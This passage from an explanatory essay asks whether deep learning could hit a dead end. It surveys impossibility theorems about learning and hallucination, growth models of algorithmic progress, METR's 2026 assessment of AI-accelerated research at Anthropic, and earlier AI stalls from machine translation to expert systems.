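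The proof goes wrong when it gives the bit strings to a method for learning human behaviour. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that such a method has to work only on human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The method could learn those moves well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's result. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every kind of data, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

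Guerzhoy also shows that the same proof would rule out tasks that computers can already do. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so he can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in the ImageNet collection" without changing the mathematics. Neural networks learned to label those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

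Language models already seem to have passed the theorem's low bar, at least for writing. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 30,000 would have a loss of about 10, while Chinchilla's was about 1.94. van Rooij and colleagues could reply that writing is only one kind of behaviour and that their theorem concerns ever more complex situations. But if human writing were as hard to learn as arbitrary strings of bits, pretraining wouldn't have worked at all. Children couldn't learn to behave like the people around them either, because the theorem applies to any learning method.

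Somebody might still repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is too hard to learn. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, and some of these, such as encryption, produce results that look random. Guerzhoy replies that the task may become easier if the training data include the steps people wrote down. If the data leave out the secret key to a perfect code, no system can learn to predict the coded message, but a person who hadn't seen the key couldn't predict it either.

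Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that deep learning can produce human-like AI. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

### Why models must sometimes be wrong

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Several theorems show that some errors are unavoidable, but the definition of "error" differs between them.

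*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses an argument that mathematicians call diagonalisation. We can number all language models and all questions, then invent a set of "true" answers. The true answer to the first question is anything other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second question is anything other than the second model's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A slightly longer argument makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

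The proof assumes only that a computer can run the models, which is true. But the "truth" in the proof is constructed solely to contradict the models and needn't have anything to do with medicine or history. If human thinking is computable, people could be added to the table of models, and the proof would apply to them too. The proof also defines hallucination so strictly that "I don't know" counts as one unless it is the correct answer.

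Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, looks at systems that may abstain. A system that always abstains never states a falsehood, so the question is how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura applies a classical result to ordinary arithmetic. No program that always stops and gives some response can answer yes to every statement that the axioms prove and no to every statement that they disprove.

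A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof or disproof of a statement if one exists. But some statements have neither, and on those it would search forever. If it has to stop and must never be wrong, it will sometimes give up on a statement that it could have settled with more time. Mathematicians are in much the same position. Imamura notes that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate. The theorem also doesn't apply to some simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where one method can settle every statement.

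The theorem most relevant to everyday use comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider how well a pretrained model can tell valid statements from errors in an equal mixture of the two. When there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and the model's probabilities match its training text reasonably well, roughly

share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

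A model that misjudges 10% of statements should therefore make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is because when many facts appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

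This result is about average errors and doesn't depend on facts invented for the proof. But it applies to a model that has just finished pretraining. Developers can then train the model to say it doesn't know, as people can when asked for a birthday they haven't heard.

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing because of how developers test them. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of getting a birthday right will score 0.1 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it answers "I don't know". If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and several other well-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing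 uncertainty. Hallucination may remain a problem for years, but developers can change how they score tests.

### No free lunch

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats any other on average when every possible set of answers is equally likely. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to seven out of ten yes-or-no questions. There are eight possible sets of answers to the other three, and whatever the learner guesses, it gets an average of 1.5 right across them. A careful statistician does no better than somebody who always answers yes. The same holds for any number of questions. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists one version of the theorem for learning and another for optimisation, along with some exceptions.

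The assumption that every set of answers is equally likely is plainly false in the real world. If it were true, a thousand sunrises would give no reason to expect another tomorrow, and human learning and science would be impossible.

The theorem does show that a successful learner needs some built-in preference for certain patterns, which researchers call an inductive bias. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, an older design suited to photographs. Deep learning could reach a dead end if its biases didn't fit something that general intelligence requires. But the theorem doesn't identify any such thing, and developers can change a network's biases by changing its design. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right biases for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't.

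### Gödel and the human mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could match a human mathematician. If they were right, the limit would apply to every kind of digital AI, including whatever might replace deep learning.

Lucas and Penrose started from a theorem by Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and that a computer could list, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the axioms can't prove. They argued that a person can nevertheless see that the statement is true, so human reasoning can't come from any such system.

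The standard reply is that the person knows the statement is true only if they know that the axioms are consistent. A program can also prove that the statement is true if the axioms are consistent. To show that they differ from a particular program, a mathematician would have to know that the program's reasoning is consistent. If the program reproduced the mathematician's own reasoning, they would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, and people often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing. A program that reasons like a person may be inconsistent too, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it.

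### What brains prove

The human brain is a physical object with general intelligence, so no correct theorem can show that such an object is impossible. Human intelligence may not be the upper limit. Scott Aaronson told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, that he saw no reason to think the brain was as intelligent as physics allows. Mundane constraints such as energy supply and the width of the birth canal limited its evolution. There are still limits above the human level, and Genewein and colleagues note that even a superintelligent system wouldn't be omnipotent.

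This is a strong argument against a permanent limit on AI as a whole, but a weaker one against a dead end for deep learning, because evolution produced the brain by a very different process from gradient descent on large amounts of data. Birds proved that heavy objects could fly, but inventors still had to show that their own machines would. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" to make a similar point.

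The results on chain of thought imply that if the brain's behaviour is computable, a transformer with suitable weights and unlimited steps could in principle reproduce it. Developers would still have to find those weights by training on data they can collect, and the finished model would have to run fast enough to be useful. No theorem shows whether deep learning can meet both requirements.

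## Whether new ideas keep coming

If deep learning lacks a necessary idea, the resulting stall will last until somebody finds it. Nobody can predict when a particular idea will arrive. But economists have measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving, and the amount tends to rise over time. AI may soon do much of that research, and experts disagree about whether this would keep progress going.

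### More researchers for the same progress

For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that keeping up this pace had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had halved about every ten years.

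Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in farming and medicine. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) report that research productivity across the economy halved about every 13 years until language models recently raised it.

Chips kept improving because companies kept hiring more researchers. If research productivity halves every 13 years, the number of researchers has to grow by about 5.5% a year to make up for it. AI companies have increased their research budgets much faster than that, which may have hidden a large fall in productivity. If so, the fall would become visible when the budgets stopped growing.

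### A model of algorithmic progress

Economists describe this with a simple equation:

(growth of A)/A = c × I^λ × A^(−β)

Whitfill and colleagues used the same equation but counted only experimental compute as effort. Here effort, I, is all research effort, including that of people and AI systems. A is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effect of compute. The left side is A's yearly growth as a share of its present level, and c is a constant. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. λ is lower if researchers often duplicate each other's work. The larger β is, the harder further improvements become as algorithms get better.

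If effort stays constant, multiplying both sides by A^β shows that A^β rises by the same amount every year. In the long run, A therefore grows in proportion to t^(1/β), where t is time. A has no ceiling, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

Now suppose AI does the research, and better algorithms supply proportionally more of it, so that I grows in step with A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as algorithms improve if λ/β is greater than 1, stays the same if the ratio is exactly 1, and falls if it is lower. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take this long:

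| Doubling | Constant effort, β = 1 | AI effort, λ = 0.5, β = 1 | AI effort, λ = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2nd | 2 years | 1.4 years | 8 months |
| 4th | 8 years | 2.8 years | 4 months |
| 10th | 512 years | 23 years | 16 days |

In the constant-effort column, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes so long that people would call it a stall. In the last column, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding at some point, for instance when the algorithms are close to the best possible ones.

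In the middle column, the ratio is below 1, which rules out runaway progress. Even so, with AI effort all ten doublings take only about 75 years, instead of more than 1,000. Avoiding a stall therefore requires much less from automated research than runaway progress does.

The equation also treats progress as smooth. It describes a stream of improvements reasonably well, but a stall caused by one missing idea would look like a flat stretch followed by a jump, and the equation can't predict when the jump would come.

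### Where better algorithms have come from

To forecast with the equation, researchers need to know how fast algorithms have improved, but their estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Better data may also account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. These problems affect any estimate of β, because it depends on comparing the improvement in algorithms with the effort that went into them.

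Some of the measured progress may come from old ideas. Suppose a new design needs a tenth of the compute of the old one to reach the same loss, and this advantage doubles whenever developers use ten times as much compute. After four tenfold increases, the new design is 160 times as efficient as the old one would be at that scale. A graph of algorithmic progress would show the gain growing 16-fold without any new ideas.

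*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that, of the innovations it reviewed, the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, accounted for most of the progress. The size of that gain depends on scale. So does the gain from following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to train on more text instead of making models as large as possible, but that change cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over much of the range developers use.

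This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that past gains came largely from many small improvements. If a few large ideas produced most of the gains, progress is more likely to come in bursts, with longer gaps between them. Part of that progress would also end when training runs stopped growing, because the advantage of the existing ideas would stop growing too.

Recent events at Anthropic fit the small-improvements view better. Its models began improving faster even though its training compute did not grow faster, and no publicly known replacement for the transformer explains the change. The faster improvement could still have come from one large idea that Anthropic has kept secret.

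Researchers can also overlook a good idea because they have tested it only on small models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs to keep track of earlier text. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became an important part of several large models. If researchers have already published the missing idea but tried it only on small models, a stall could end when somebody tests it on a large one.

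### When everyone works on the same approach

Finding a missing idea takes longer if everybody tries the same few approaches. Suppose 1,000 teams each have a 0.1% chance per year of finding it. If they all try different approaches, the chance that at least one team succeeds within a year is 63%. If they share ten approaches, and teams with the same approach succeed or fail together, the chance is 1%.

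Lu, Bao and colleagues looked for this kind of crowding in 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the most distinctive keywords in each abstract and calculated how unevenly researchers' attention was spread across them. Their measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and close to 1 when a few get nearly all of it. It had hardly changed for decades, but it rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025.

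AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to more than 55% over the same period. Lu and colleagues divided computer science into AI, systems and theory. Of the moves researchers made between these fields, 54% were into AI, whereas an even split would put a third of them there.

They also counted ideas, defining an idea as a noun that appeared in at least ten papers two years running. New nouns became more common after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, then less common. The number of nouns in active use eventually fell below the level a growth curve predicted, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough uses up some of the variety from which the next one would come. They found the same cycle in structural biology after AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

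Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, points out that researchers can describe a new method in old words, and that a fashionable noun may not refer to a discovery. The study also can't separate the transformer's influence from that of the money and compute that arrived at the same time, and it leaves out most unpublished company research. Lu and colleagues say it is too soon after the arrival of large language models to draw a firm conclusion.

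A smaller share of papers doesn't necessarily mean less research. The share outside AI fell from 60% to 45%, so the number of those papers fell only if the total grew by less than a third. Research has become more concentrated, but this coincided with some of AI's fastest progress, and the study doesn't show that it has delayed any breakthroughs.

The history of deep learning gives a better reason to worry. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they became the dominant approach. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that this was partly because an idea can beat a better one if it suits the available hardware and software. Researchers had described the main method for training deep networks by the 1980s, but it became practical on a large scale only after companies developed fast graphics chips for video games.

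Deep learning now has hardware suited to it, an advantage it once lacked. Manufacturers design AI chips around the large matrix multiplications that transformers use, so an approach that needs a different kind of calculation may look slow and expensive in early tests, even if it would eventually work better. As companies spend more on these chips, alternatives become harder to test fairly. A stall might weaken this advantage slightly, since researchers have less reason to stay with an approach that has stopped improving.

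AI might not search more widely for ideas than people do. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) examined 41 million papers and found that those combining more distant fields tended to be less disruptive, that is, less likely to displace the work they built on. The paper suggests that today's AI, which is very good at combining existing knowledge, may struggle to break away from established paradigms. This is a correlation among papers written by people, so it is only weak evidence about AI. Thousands of copies of the same model may also tend to pursue the same ideas, which would concentrate research even more narrowly.

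### Inside Anthropic

The best current evidence on whether ideas are running out is METR's assessment of Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute, staffing and spending on AI agents. It also saw the benchmark scores of unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public.

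METR estimated the speedup by comparing how fast the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index rose before and after October 2025. According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks the true figure is probably around 2 but could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3.

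Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because it includes newer, unreleased models. The index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement on other work. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

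None of these estimates is below 1, so they show no sign that Anthropic was slowing down, though how much it sped up is very uncertain.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is now improving 1.9 times as fast as before, it would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

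METR also looked for anything that might hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, including a shortage of data, algorithmic improvements, or compute for training or experiments. It found no significant bottleneck. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its final view.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. The evidence Anthropic removed included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. METR says that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

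Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, so it had a reason to appear to be improving quickly. But METR reached its own conclusions. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR found a speedup because it was looking for one.

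### How much the researchers sped up

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

If training compute grows no faster than before, the acceleration in effective compute must come entirely from better algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speedup came from AI.

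Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each, so tripling that rate with the same experiments takes nine times as much labour. This gives a range of about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 to account for the easy improvements that the faster research has already used up.

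Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express. The agreement is limited support for either figure. Cotra's is very uncertain, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the whole company's.

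The amount of code suggests a smaller number. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that researchers' total output therefore more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. That is a large assumption, because AI often writes longer code than necessary. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

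A survey at OpenAI suggests an even smaller effect. For *Research acceleration*, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, when asked separately about staff, 40% of its staff. In Greenblatt's proposed model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a 30% cut in compute slows progress by about 15%, and a 40% cut in staff slows it by about 24%. If researchers thought the agents were worth exactly these sacrifices, their answers imply that the agents made progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The researchers may have been reluctant to give up colleagues, and the results may not apply to Anthropic, but people who had become 12 times as productive should have been willing to give up much more.

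### Who gets the credit

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, which is different from the compute researchers use for experiments. When AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy or set aside more compute to test them.

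Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model to estimate how much of the speedup comes from AI and how much from compute. If AI makes labour four times as productive and compute for experiments stays the same, progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times, as fast. If the company also quadruples its experimental compute, progress is four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, AI supplied 55% of that speedup and compute supplied the rest. Applying the same split to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, which matches Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

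This depends on whether Anthropic increased its experimental compute that much, and outsiders don't have the figures. Its total spending on compute has grown fairly steadily. To make experimental compute grow much faster than before, Anthropic would have had to take chips from other uses, such as serving customers, while demand was rising very quickly. So the share Tadepalli attributes to compute may be too high.

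The credit also depends on the question. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made compute more useful, then without AI neither speedup would have happened, and METR's 80% is a reasonable answer. But separating the two speedups matters for predicting a stall. A company can double the share of its chips that it uses for experiments from 25% to 50%, and again to 100%, but then it has none left to move. If much of the acceleration came from moving chips, that part will end unless the total supply also grows faster.

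### Diminishing returns to AI researchers

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) makes the strongest case against a self-sustaining loop, estimating that the effect of better AI on further AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for the loop to sustain itself. If the strength of this effect corresponds to λ/β in the growth model, that ratio is only about 0.1 to 0.2.

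One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens.

The comparison probably understates how useful AI is. Researchers can't run more experiments than their chips allow, however many tokens they use, and AI may help them choose better experiments rather than run more. They also use agents for other work, such as checking on training runs. But if compute limits the number of experiments, Tadepalli's point becomes stronger, and AI labour alone will speed up research less than its growth suggests.

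In a later essay, Naam discusses running many AI agents in parallel. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on its Navier–Stokes proof, which is about a hundred years of work for a single agent. Naam objects that this figure doesn't measure how much the last few thousand agents contributed.

Agents can divide separate jobs well, since two agents can fix two bugs in the time one needs to fix one. But Naam finds that adding agents to a single hard problem brings at best roughly logarithmic gains, so each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. Going from one agent to a billion would then help only nine times as much as going from one to ten. In some experiments, the gains shrank even faster or stopped.

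Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume much better returns. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the research output, so λ is 1. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, so λ is about 1.4. Greenblatt's exponent for labour, with compute held fixed, is 0.55. With values this far apart, the same growth equation can predict either an explosion or a long slowdown.

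Naam admits that there is less data on large teams of agents than he would like, and the experiments used today's models. They measured the benefit of adding agents, but AI can also make each researcher faster. Cotra makes the same distinction, arguing that a tenfold speedup is like having ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more useful than having ten people. Someone could therefore accept all of Naam's evidence on parallel agents and still believe most of Cotra's argument.

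The METR assessment came out after Naam's first essay, which has a section headed "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration". There are now signs of acceleration at Anthropic. Still, a company can speed up a great deal without having a self-sustaining loop. In the growth model with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, if AI suddenly increases research effort tenfold, algorithms at first improve about 3.2 times as fast. If effort then stays at the new level, the growth rate returns to its original value once algorithms have become 3.2 times as good. This takes seven or eight months if algorithms were tripling every year before the increase.

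Anthropic's faster pace could therefore be the start of an intelligence explosion, or a boost that fades unless AI keeps getting better at research. We can't yet tell which from the published evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree widely about whether harder ideas or limited compute would stop the feedback loop of AI improving AI research. A company could test the effect of limited compute by giving some of its research teams a tenth of the usual amount and measuring how much less they discover.

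### Automated research as a way out

If progress stalled, companies could use AI to look for ways to restart it, at least in the parts of research that AI can already do. From March to October 2026, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them. OpenAI says people remain central to the research.

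This kind of help is most useful when researchers have more ideas than they have time to try. Agents could search decades of neglected papers and test hundreds of methods at a larger scale than the original researchers could. If the missing idea has already been published but is underrated, as multi-query attention was, such a search might find it within a year or two.

Automated research would help less in a stall caused by a compute shortage, because the agents would use the same chips as the experiments. They could still look for ways to get more from each chip, and any improvement would free some chips for further research.

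A stall would be hardest to overcome if AI lacked an ability that good research requires. If models can't learn from months of experience, for example, they may never develop the judgement to tell a promising failure from a hopeless one, and researchers might need that judgement to find a method for learning from experience. People would then have to find the missing idea themselves, with AI running the experiments. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

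## How earlier stalls in AI ended

AI research has stalled before, and each time respected experts thought they had found a deep obstacle. They were often right, but the field still recovered from the four best-known stalls, usually after ten to twenty years and sometimes with different methods.

### Machine translation after 1966

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English sentences such as "Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil". Ten years later, machine translation had made so little further progress that its American government sponsors asked a committee, ALPAC, to review it. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), concluded that useful translation of general scientific text without human help was not "in immediate prospect".

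The translation programs relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and had trouble with words that have several meanings. The Russian word *luk* can mean an onion or an archer's bow. ALPAC printed four programs' translations of an article about sending plants and animals into space. Two listed "onion/bow" among the seeds on board, and another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT, called this a "semantic barrier", because a program would have to understand a text to translate it well.

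ALPAC also had practical evidence. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Readers of physics papers were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension with uncorrected machine translations than with human ones. There was also no shortage of human translators. But ALPAC didn't say that machine translation was impossible, and Yngve was convinced it would one day be feasible.

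Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, criticises the committee for comparing the 1954 sentences with the later output. The early program handled only a small set of sentences its makers had prepared for, while later programs had to translate whatever they received. Still, the comparison helps to explain why the first demonstration misled people, since a program that translates only sentences about fuel and explosives never has to decide whether a word means "onion" or "bow".

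American government funding for machine translation largely disappeared for about twenty years, although a few projects continued. In 1975, Locke wrote in *Machine Translation* that computers still could not predict meaning. Research revived in the 1980s and produced the first operational systems, according to Hutchins in *Machine Translation*, but people often still had to correct the results.

Researchers got past the semantic barrier by letting programs learn from existing translations. In the late 1980s, a team at IBM began to use the records of Canada's parliament, which exist in both English and French. A program trained this way can learn that *luk* usually becomes "onion" when the words for peas and carrots are nearby, without anyone writing a rule for it. Neural networks greatly improved the translations in the 2010s. The stall lasted about fifteen or twenty years if it ended with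 the first operational systems, but forty or fifty if it ended when people could rely on uncorrected translations for everyday use.

### Neural networks and the XOR problem

The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, was an early neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights and the threshold.

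A perceptron like this can't learn "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂, it would have to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

If w₁ and w₂ are both greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t. Since t can't be negative, 2t is at least t, so the sum is also greater than t. This contradicts the last row, so no amount of training can find values of w₁, w₂ and t that satisfy every row.

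Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved similar limits for larger perceptrons that first pass a picture through a set of fixed detectors. If each detector covers only a small area, the perceptron can't determine whether a long figure is in one piece. They imagined a figure in two pieces that are joined by changing either its left end or its right end, but not both. Each change alone must add enough evidence to push the total over the threshold. No detector covers both ends, so making both changes adds the evidence from each, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

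One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves XOR. This hidden unit, h, switches on only if the two inputs add up to more than 1.5, which means that both are on. The output unit then answers 1 if

x₁ + x₂ − 2h > 0.5

With one input on, the left side is 1, so the answer is 1. With both on, the left side is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the answer is correctly 0.

The stall in neural network research began a few years before *Perceptrons* came out. Researchers knew by the early 1960s that extra layers would help, but they didn't know how to train them. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried repeatedly to find a rule for adjusting two layers at once, then moved on in the mid-1960s to adaptive filters, which later became standard in modems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also gave up and built a robot controlled by hand-written programs.

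Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* gave people a reason to think the stall was permanent. It reported that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the tasks became harder, and that larger machines and longer runs usually helped little. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about networks with many trainable layers, only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" (as quoted on the site Quotewise), and they called it an important research problem to find out whether they were right.

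O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That is harsh, since Minsky and Papert had labelled it a guess, but many readers did not separate the guess from the proofs. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, conceded that his book with Minsky misleadingly suggested that the simple networks it analysed were the heart of the whole approach.

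The training problem came partly from the sharp threshold. A tiny change to a weight in an early layer usually leaves the final answer the same, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. If each unit's output rises smoothly instead, a tiny change has a tiny effect that researchers can calculate. Backpropagation calculates this effect for every weight at once, starting from the error at the output and working backwards. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized the method in 1986, about twenty years after Widrow's group had stopped looking for such a method. Paul Werbos had described a version of it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people noticed.

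Faster computers were not the main reason for this revival. Papert pointed out that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s all ran on small computers and could easily have run in 1970. In one, a network took 2,232 training cycles to learn XOR. Papert took the slow learning as a warning, and argued that nobody had shown that such networks would work on problems of realistic size. Neural networks fell out of favour again in the 1990s, and nobody answered his objection convincingly until 2012.

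### Search after the Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Many AI programs at the time solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps. In his survey for the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he argued that the field had failed to recognise the combinatorial explosion, the extremely rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger.

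Suppose a robot has ten possible actions at every step. It has a million possible six-step plans and a trillion twelve-step plans. A computer a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving, this explosion in the number of possibilities quickly cancelled out the advantage of more powerful computers. He found that programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem, which left little hope for a general method.

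John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics, or shortcuts, to reduce it. McCarthy had bet £250 that chess programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978. He lost, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Deep Blue combined brute force with heuristics. It examined about 200 million positions a second, and its programmers had worked with grandmasters to tune how it evaluated them. It also skipped lines of play that couldn't affect its choice of move. In the best case, this kind of pruning cuts the number of positions to about its square root, so a program can look twice as far ahead.

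Programs later learned their own heuristics. AlphaZero learned to judge positions and choose which moves to consider by playing against itself. In 2017 it beat one of the best chess programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Blind search still fails, as Lighthill argued, but the knowledge needed to guide a search doesn't have to come from people, at least in games that a computer can practise as much as it needs to.

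An overview accompanying the *Lighthill Report* says that British funders' loss of confidence in AI lasted almost a decade. It ended after a meeting in September 1982 led to a large national programme, which included research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The programme funded systems that used large amounts of human knowledge to keep the search small, so it did not depend on a general solution to the combinatorial explosion.

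### Expert systems and the cost of rules

An expert system applies hundreds or thousands of "if–then" rules, which engineers usually write after interviewing specialists. A rule for assembling computers might require a second cabinet if the first is full and the customer has ordered another disk drive. An early program called Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, had impressed even Lighthill. In the 1980s, companies spent heavily on similar systems for business.

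The best-known of these was XCON, which checked and completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. It was useful, but by 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year as the products changed. Rules can also interfere with each other, so engineers had to find the minority of pairs that were related, out of about 19 million.

Experts also know many things they can't put into rules. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the phone but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger do it. When a case fell outside the rules, an expert system could give an absurd answer that a person with common sense would have rejected.

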